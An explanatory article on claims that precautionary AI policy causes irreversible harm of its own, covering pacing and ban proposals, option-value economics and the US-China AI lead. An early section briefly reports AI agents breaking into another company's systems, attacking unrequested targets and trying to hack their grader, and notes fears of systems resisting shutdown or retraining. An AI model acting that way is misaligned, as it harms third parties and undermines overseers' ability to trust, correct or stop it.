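# Claims that precautionary AI policy carries irreversible risks of its own

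## The dispute and the policies at issue

Precautionary AI policy is any measure that slows, sets conditions on, or forbids the development or deployment of artificial intelligence before there is proof of harm. Such measures range from mandatory testing of new models to a worldwide ban. Supporters usually present them as the safe choice because, if the danger turns out to be small, society has lost only some time and money. Critics argue that caution can itself do permanent damage, for example by handing the technology to an authoritarian state or by creating restrictions that nobody ever lifts.

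### The argument from irreversible catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. The definition includes a world in which people survive but live indefinitely under a regime or machine that they cannot remove. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into academic use in 2002.

People who fear such an outcome from AI usually expect it to result from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Small cases have already occurred. In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident caused little damage. The worry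 is that a far more capable system with the same fault could keep people from switching it off or retraining it.

Societies learn to manage most technologies by trial and error. After an aircraft crashes, engineers find the cause, and later aircraft crash less. If a technology caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Since a legislature can repeal a needless restriction but cannot undo a catastrophe, it seems to follow that people who are unsure should err towards caution. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, argues that uncertainty about so large a harm is enough, even without a known probability, to invoke the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of proof is no reason to delay protection.

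A little algebra shows where the dispute lies. Let L be the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy, Δp the amount by which a policy lowers the probability of one, and D the cost of delay. The policy is worth having when

Δp × L > D

L is so large that a small Δp will do. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, a cut of one percentage point in the chance of extinction saves 80 million lives in expectation, and many philosophers would add the generations who might have followed. But D here stands for a cost that society can later make good. The critics think a term is missing. Suppose the policy itself carries a probability q of some other loss, M, that nobody could undo except at a prohibitive cost. The test becomes

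Δp × L > D + q × M

If M is anywhere near as large as L, the size of L alone no longer settles the matter. The answer then depends on whether caution removes more permanent risk than it adds.

### From denying the risk to pricing the caution

Much of the older opposition disputed L or the probability attached to it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three such arguments from the popular debate: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger lies in human weakness and not in machines, and that people will have many chances to step in before anything goes badly wrong. Many critics now concede more. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* treats the threat as less pressing than alarmists believe, but accepts that developers must address it before they build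 superintelligent systems. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* grants that extinction is worth taking seriously, and its title names harm to innovation as the competing concern. Critics who grant this much have to argue about the harm caution does. Others still reject the threat itself. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" on September 14, 2026, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports, though two weeks later he signed an accord under which companies promise to monitor the alignment of their models.

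The American legal scholar John McGinnis made an earlier version of this argument in a 2010 essay, *Accelerating AI*, and returned to the subject in a Cambridge handbook chapter, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*. He doubts that intelligence brings a will to dominate, but his case against a ban does not depend on that doubt. He argues that no government could verify that others were obeying a ban, so law-abiding countries would give up the technology while the rest kept it. He also argues that capable AI would help people foresee and manage other dangers, and that a ban would forfeit this help. He proposes instead that governments fund research into AI that stays friendly to human interests, which suggests that he sees some risk of AI not staying friendly.

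### The policies, from mild to severe

Precautionary AI policies differ so much that an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, the objection that a policy would require a world police force does not apply to a rule that companies publish reports.

The mildest laws require disclosure and testing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

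Federal policy has so far been gentler because it is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asks companies for early access to new models for up to 30 days before release. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) says an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, which the White House dropped after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. In September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would go further. It would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, but only where there is an "imminent catastrophic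 risk".

Pacing sits well above that. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now: the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of this process as a system that designs and develops the next one with no human help. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would misbehave. He believes researchers can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

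Amodei's September plan has three steps. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. For the last step, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he outlines four tiers of cooperation, from bans on uses such as bioweapons to limits on the overall pace of development. Throughout, he wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to keep the American lead over China.

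In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, not just before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block any that failed. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. An agency would also set capability thresholds, each with its own safety requirements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, identifies the feature that distinguishes this plan from the Frontier Act: the agency could stop a model for being too capable for its safeguards, without having to show an imminent danger.

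In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop altogether, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would then add 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The actual delay could be shorter, because older models and human researchers would keep working during each wait, or longer, because Amodei would let the agency extend the period. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), so six would total 84 days. Häggström compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to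 85.

There is also some doubt about how hard Anthropic will push for Amodei's outline. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out in the Common Dreams report that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have limited the government's blocking power to cases of imminent catastrophic harm, a limit that Amodei's outline removes.

The next step up is prohibition by one country. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part outlaws superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily do so after modification. The second is a system able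 to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first definition might cover systems not far from those already on sale. The House text, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, is narrower and refers to AI that surpasses people in most fields.

The temporary part is a pause covering any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the California and New York threshold. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, with no fixed end date. From then on, advanced systems would need federal approval. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face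 what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seek a ban everywhere else, through treaties and export controls. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it has stayed in committee. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

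Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a halt that is global from the start and has no set end. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it, and that national laws therefore cannot be enough. They propose a treaty that would put the world's advanced AI chips under international monitoring and ban unmonitored clusters above a small limit, which they suggest setting at about eight of the best chips of 2024. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with states willing to destroy a data centre that broke it.

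### What the critics claim, and who they are

Six claims recur in the case against these policies.

- If democracies slow down, an authoritarian state, usually China, will build the most powerful AI first and keep the advantage for good. Amodei uses this claim against a pause, and Trump, with his line "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", treats the whole field as a race with one winner.
- A worldwide halt would need surveillance and force on a scale that could harden into lasting tyranny. The investor Peter Thiel pressed this point in a series of lectures in 2025.
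- Safety rules will come to serve the largest AI companies and shut their rivals out for good. Hot Air brings this charge against Amodei from the right, while two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, fear that his plan would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".
- People die every year whom AI-driven medicine could have saved, and no later progress will bring them back. The investor Marc Andreessen made this claim in a 2023 manifesto, in which he likened such deaths to a form of murder.
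- A restriction meant to be temporary will prove impossible to lift, and humanity will never get advanced AI at all. Bostrom, who did so much to make existential risk a subject of study, voiced this worry in a 2023 interview that drew a long round of replies, among them *Bostrom Goes Unheard*.
- Computing power and methods will pile up unused during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends, faster than anyone can manage. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued along these lines in 2023.

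The people who make these claims do not form a single camp, as Amodei's position shows. Opponents of his pacing plan say that it would hobble American companies while China races on. Amodei, who shares much the same fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also argues that the benefits of AI are great and says he believes careful developers can build it safely. If every country stopped together, only the fear about authoritarian states would no longer apply. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as saying in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, but this did not commit him to a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether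 he would accept an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and suspects that he would not.

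## What makes a loss irreversible

The critics' case depends on M, the irreversible loss that a cautious policy might cause. It is hard to decide which losses count as M, because every loss is irreversible in one sense. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that if a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody will ever have that oil at the time they would have had it without the delay. The same is true of the work someone would have done in an afternoon they spent playing tennis.

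In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes the senses of "irreversible" used in thermodynamics, medicine and economics, and asks whether each only describes a change or also judges it. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk into coffee irreversible is only describing it, while a doctor who calls a patient's blindness irreversible is also reporting something bad. The legal scholar J.B. Ruhl (2007), after discussions with Manson, notes in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance* that all systems are irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can unwind time. In that sense, saying that caution does irreversible harm adds nothing to saying that it does harm. Ruhl argues that the practical question is how hard it would be to get a system back to roughly the path it was on. He calls the worst cases "high-resistance irreversibility", where this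 may take more effort than a society can manage, even if someone could work out what to do.

Scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 articles that relied on one or both concepts and found that about three-quarters gave no definition. Some authors meant that nobody could ever reverse the change, as when a species goes extinct. Others meant only that nobody could reverse it within a period that people care about, which varies widely. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A national lead in AI that lasted a century would be permanent on the political horizon but temporary on the ethical one.

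A permanent loss matters only if it is a large change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein notes, but nobody proposes special precautions against it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists made the idea more precise in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined an authority that must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Decision-makers usually replace each uncertain cost or benefit with its average and choose the option with the greater net benefit. Both papers showed that this method leads them to choose the irreversible option too often.

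An authority that keeps the forest this year can still log it next year, after learning more about what the forest is worth. Logging it now gives up that option, because the forest cannot be recovered. Comparing the two choices by their average value leaves out this advantage of waiting, which exists even for a decision-maker who cares only about the expected total and does not mind risk. Someone who expects to know more before making later choices should therefore take a less irreversible position today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for it in subjects' choices.

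Fisher later set out three conditions for the effect, which Sunstein quotes. The future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the options is irreversible. When all three hold, the reversible option deserves some extra credit in the calculation. That credit is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when information will arrive before anyone has to choose. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact definition:

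quasi-option value = (value of waiting, if one will learn) − (value of waiting, if one will not)

### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new AI system. Deployment brings an immediate benefit of 10. The system then has a 0.8 probability of turning out well and bringing another 100, and a 0.2 probability of turning out badly and causing a loss of 300. Once the system is out, nobody can withdraw it. The government can instead wait for one period and give up the 10.

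| Choice | If the system is good (0.8) | If the system is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 100 | 10 − 300 | 30 |
| Wait, learn which it is, deploy only if good | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 100 | −300 | 20 |

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the government would approve the system today, since 30 is more than zero. But waiting and learning is worth 80, because the government keeps nearly all of the good outcome and avoids the bad one. Waiting without learning is worth 20, so the quasi-option value is 80 − 20 = 60.

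The 60 is the largest immediate benefit that the government should be willing to give up to get the information. If the early benefit were 60 instead of 10, deploying now would be worth 60 + 80 − 60 = 80, the same as waiting. With any larger early benefit, the government should deploy now.

Some economists would report 50 for the same example, because they compare waiting with the best choice available today and so subtract 30 from 80. Traeger traces this second measure to the literature on business investment, while the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, calls it "quasi-option value". The two figures differ by the 10 that the government loses through delay, and waiting is the better choice by either measure.

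The recommendation would change if the government could deploy the system, watch what happened, and withdraw a bad system before the damage occurred. Deploying at once would then be worth 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 90, which beats the 80 from waiting. So the size of the possible harm does not by itself justify waiting. It also matters whether anyone could act on the bad news in time.

The government also has to learn something by waiting. If it learns nothing, as in a moratorium during which nobody does any useful testing, deploying now (30) is better than deploying later (20), because the delay only loses the early benefit. Suppose instead that a period of testing exposes a fraction s of bad systems and never rejects a good one. The value of waiting is then 20 + 60s, which exceeds 30 when s is above one-sixth. With these numbers, even a rather poor test would justify the wait.

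Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about a project's consequences would arrive with time, whether or not anybody went ahead with it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this assumption "independent learning." Sometimes, however, the only way to find out is to go ahead. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can then vanish, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Amodei's objection to a slowdown in 2023 is an argument of this type. On that view, a pause then would have resembled the third row of the table.

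Most new technologies probably allow some learning both from scaling up and from waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that learns in both ways but can never scale back down. The firm may also care too little about harm to others, so a regulator has to decide how to restrain it. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the firm learns. This is a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Limiting growth now preserves the option to halt later. The regulator in this model can easily raise the cap after good news, but real governments may find that harder.

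The table's figure of 80 also depends on the government being able to lift its restraint. A government that could never lift it would get 0 from waiting, and one that would find it hard to lift would get something between 0 and 80.

These payoffs are also invented, and they make the quasi-option value look large. Few real estimates exist. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but this mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The same may be true of AI, where people disagree by enormous factors about how likely and how severe the bad outcome is. Changing the 300 to 3,000 would matter far more than any refinement in the theory of waiting.

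### Losses that nothing else makes good

So far, gains and losses have been on one scale, where they can cancel. Sunstein thinks this misses part of what people mean by "irreversible." When they call the loss of the last tigers irreversible, they mean that it closes off an option or would be expensive to compensate for, but also that a species is a different kind of thing from money and that nothing else would make up for it.

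Sunstein adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable. People trade them against other things, and a government that refused to do so would struggle to build a road. For this reason the second sense does not yield a number the way quasi-option value does, or point to a particular policy. It is a warning against treating the loss as a sum of money that somebody could repay. A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), presents the two ideas together: a loss can be irreparable because nothing would restore the earlier state, or because what people can do is not enough.

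In the AI dispute, a loss is often irreversible in one sense but not the other. A company that builds a data centre and then may not use it has lost an investment that it cannot recover, but somebody could pay it back in full. When a patient dies because a medicine came two years late, nothing can make up for the death, but society still has the option to use the medicine. Calling both losses irreversible is true but not very informative. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses, since it destroys things that nothing could replace and leaves no later choices for anyone to make.

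### When both choices are irreversible

Only one of the options in the forest example is irreversible. Sunstein warns that real problems are seldom so tidy, and writes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that cuts its use of coal to protect the climate may build nuclear plants instead, which carry permanent risks of their own, and it will in any case spend money on new equipment that it cannot get back. Fisher, who helped to invent quasi-option value, conceded that in the abstract nobody can tell whether the concept supports early action on climate or delay. Sunstein concluded that the permanent losses from warming justified the permanent losses from preventing it, but he had to weigh their size and likelihood because the principle alone did not settle the question.

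Climate policy is the closest precedent for the AI dispute because both waiting and acting early can cause irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases accumulate, and some stay in the air for centuries, so a country that waits too long cannot undo its emissions. But a country that scraps its coal plants early cannot recover the cost if warming turns out to be mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed these irreversibilities as opposing considerations. The prospect of better information is a reason to emit less now, in case the damage proves severe, but also to sink less money into pollution control now, in case it proves mild.

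Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers. In 1994 Kolstad ran a version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, in which the damage from warming was uncertain. He found that the sunk investment had the stronger effect, according to Ha-Duong's *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (1998). One plausible reason is that a country that has emitted too much can often compensate by cutting harder later, but can do little with equipment it turns out not to need. Kolstad reported a similar result in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), where the accumulation of gases had no significant effect of this kind.

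Critics of AI precaution could take some encouragement from a respectable body of economics in which the harm that caution does to future choices has sometimes outweighed the harm it prevents. But researchers disagreed. Ha-Duong notes that Ulph and Ulph backed Kolstad, while Nordhaus found that uncertainty raised the best level of emission control by about half, and Peck and Teisberg found that it made little difference for the first few decades. In Ha-Duong's own model, policymakers chose strong or weak cuts for about twenty years, learned how bad the damage would be, and then chose a final ceiling for carbon dioxide. The irreversibility of emissions was usually the stronger effect. The option value of strong early cuts was about half of what they would otherwise have appeared to cost. Five years later, Fisher and Narain (2003) also sided with Kolstad.

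Kolstad compared sunk investment only with climate irreversibilities "other than catastrophic effects". Catastrophe is the main thing that the stronger AI policies are meant to prevent, so his ranking cannot be carried over to them. Caution in these climate models wastes only money, and a growing economy can absorb some of that loss. Critics of AI precaution have much larger losses in mind, such as permanent tyranny. If they are right about those, the climate models understate their case too.

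*Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A government can choose how much irreversibility to build into its own precautions. However, a temporary AI restriction might not stay temporary, a point critics discuss at length.

### Four questions to put to each claim

The word "irreversible" applies to the afternoon of tennis, the scrapped coal plant and human extinction alike. Four questions help tell such losses apart when someone claims that a policy, or the lack of one, would do permanent damage.

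1. Can anyone restore the lost state? This should mean something close to the old state, as Ruhl suggests, since nobody ever gets back exactly what was there before. A country might regain a competitive AI industry even if the firms in it were new. It could not regain the people who had died.

2. How long would restoration take, and what would it cost? A repair that takes five years and one that takes five centuries are both possible, but the second is of no use to anyone now alive. A cost that one company could not bear might also be small for a country.

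3. Would anyone remain who was able to do it? This is easy to forget, because for most losses the answer is obviously yes. If a legislature passes a foolish ban, the voters, courts and scientists who could put it right are still there. Under a sufficiently secure dictatorship people would be alive and might want nothing more than to restore their freedom, but be unable to act. After extinction there would be nobody to try.

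4. Is the loss total or partial? The OECD chapter gives the example of a primary forest that farmers have cleared. A secondary forest may grow back and look much the same, with some of its ecology missing. Many losses are like this, permanent in part, and the part that comes back should not count as lost.

Human extinction is the worst possible case on all four questions. Permanent loss of control to AI systems might leave people alive, so the loss could be less than total, but by definition nobody could reverse it.

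None of the four questions covers how likely the loss is. In the test that weighs a policy's benefit against its downsides, Δp × L > D + q × M, q reflects how likely the loss is and M reflects how permanent it is. An argument about one is easily mistaken for an argument about the other. For example, showing that a worldwide tyranny would last forever doesn't show that an AI treaty would produce one. Similarly, a pause could be very likely to overrun its deadline and still end eventually.

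A story also tends to become less probable as it gets longer. If a policy leads to disaster only through four steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of disaster is about 24 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to stories in which AI destroys humanity.

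## Losing the AI lead to an authoritarian state

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually point to China. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Breitbart News event in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He said that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter, and even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. Bloomberg's report of the event appears in the Straits Times as *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Bessent concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

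Five days later, reporters at President Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026) reported the exchange for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, adding that he expected winning to help with the technology's risks.

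Amodei wants to slow down, but he agrees with Bessent about the danger. One reason he gives against a pause in his November essay is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He makes the argument more fully in his September essay, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes in order to criticise. Amodei argues that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if those projects escaped the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

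Bessent's remarks are hard to reconcile. On the day of his warning in Washington, he also told an audience at a university in Dallas that China could never overtake the United States because its companies only copy American models. El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026) reports that he compared this to copying a classmate's homework, which never earns a higher mark than the classmate's. If he is right, China would have no new American models to copy during an American pause.

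Caution can do permanent damage in this way only if four things are true: slowing down would make the United States lose its lead, losing the lead would give China decisive power over other countries, that power would last indefinitely, and going faster could prevent this outcome.

### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and look up when an American model first reached it. Using this method, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies developed every model at the frontier in that period.

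Many of the other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the best Chinese models are open and most of the best American models are closed, so this is a reasonable stand-in for the national gap. The engineer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It had been 64 days behind at release. A model's lag grows daily until its maker releases a better one, so these estimates depend partly on when the lag is measured.

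The measured gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an overall gap of four months in May 2026 but six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* reports, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

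All these figures rely on release dates, and American companies often hold back their strongest models for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's average, for a true lead of about nine months. Nine months is also the upper end of the "six to nine months" that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, gave when he argued that every month counts (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

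The lead may already be shrinking, even without a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and two short trends are a weak basis for a forecast, especially when open models improve partly by copying closed ones.

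### How long a lead lasts when the leader slows down

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows to 70 per cent of its former speed, while China carries on at full speed. China then gains 0.3 months of progress on the United States every month, and the lead lasts

9 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 30 months

Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay. Thirty months at 70 per cent speed sets American progress back by nine months, as much as a nine-month stop would. If its rival never slows, a country can delay its own progress only by the length of its lead without falling behind. Amodei accepts this limit. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold.

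The six waits that Häggström imagined would add 12 to 18 months, enough to lose a nine-month lead if Chinese labs kept working at full speed.

Chinese labs probably would not keep up their pace if American labs slowed down, because they would have less American work to draw on. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. They train on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. They also buy training data months after American labs do, at a fraction of the price, and learn which research ideas work without paying for the failed experiments.

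Suppose American labs slow to 70 per cent of their normal speed and Chinese labs slow half as much, to 85 per cent. The nine-month American lead then lasts 60 months, instead of the 30 it would last if Chinese labs did not slow. American labs can be delayed by 18 months before they lose it. If Chinese labs slow as much as American ones, the gap never closes.

| Lead at the start | China at full speed | China slows to 85% | China slows to 70% |
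|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 20 months | no end |
| 7 months | 23 months | 47 months | no end |
| 9 months | 30 months | 60 months | no end |

Nobody has measured which column is closest to the truth, and the best evidence is indirect. American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese labs, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates from past trends that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It calculates that Chinese labs make up about half of that gap through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would make the United States lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. Holding back finished models for longer might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer to copy them.

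Copying also becomes less useful as the follower gets closer. A lab that has caught up has nobody left to copy, and would need its own chips and discoveries to pull ahead. Bessent's warning was about China pulling away from the United States, not just catching up with it.

The 13-month figure corresponds to a factor of 16 in computing power, or four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. By this rough estimate, American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would put the loss at about four to seven months.

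Some precautionary policies would shrink a lead much faster than others. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. A country moving at 98 per cent of its rival's speed would take more than 37 years to lose a nine-month lead. The worry about China is therefore a poor reason to oppose mandatory testing or incident reports, but a much better reason to oppose the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which would nearly halt American frontier development, with no fixed end date, while other countries were free to continue.

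All of this assumes that progress is steady. If AI systems start doing most of the work of AI research, whoever gets there first may speed up sharply, and the gap to a follower a few months behind could grow instead of shrink. A country's lead would then matter most when self-improvement begins, and a country that had already used up its lead would be worse off. However, automated research also needs chips, which China is short of.

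### What chip controls contribute

Both slowing down and American controls on chip exports affect the lead. Testifying for Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can produce the most advanced chips, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of such controls. According to an analysis cited by The Decoder, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

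Despite the controls, Chinese firms still have access to American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centres abroad, which American rules allow. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on chips they could not have bought at home.

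Governments could close some of these gaps. After Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Anthropic has found early signs that its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects copiers to find ways round them. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks.

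China can retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones, and many components for American data centres. Still, a government that feared losing the lead could tighten controls and slow down at the same time, as Amodei proposes. Some people who have argued that America must win the race have instead pushed to sell China more chips, as Sacks did while in office.

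### Whether a lead becomes decisive power

A seven-month lead on a set of tests is far short of world domination. The argument that one could lead to the other goes back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

AI might produce such a lead because it can do research. A country whose systems improve themselves could turn a head start of a few months into a lead of several generations of technology. It could then put millions of copies to work on weapons, cyberattacks and factory design, and disable its rivals' defences before they could respond. Fear of something like this influenced American policy well before Trump's second term. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to the belief that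 the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Anthropic similarly argues in a policy paper about 2028 that democracies must lead and that they could squander their advantage in computing power.

Bauschard thinks this argument skips most of its steps, though he does not want the United States to abandon AI. He asks what China would be leading in, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more AI in its hospitals and factories. He argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could cripple American infrastructure and the United States could neither stop the attack nor recover from it, that would be a serious danger, but a ranking of models would not show it.

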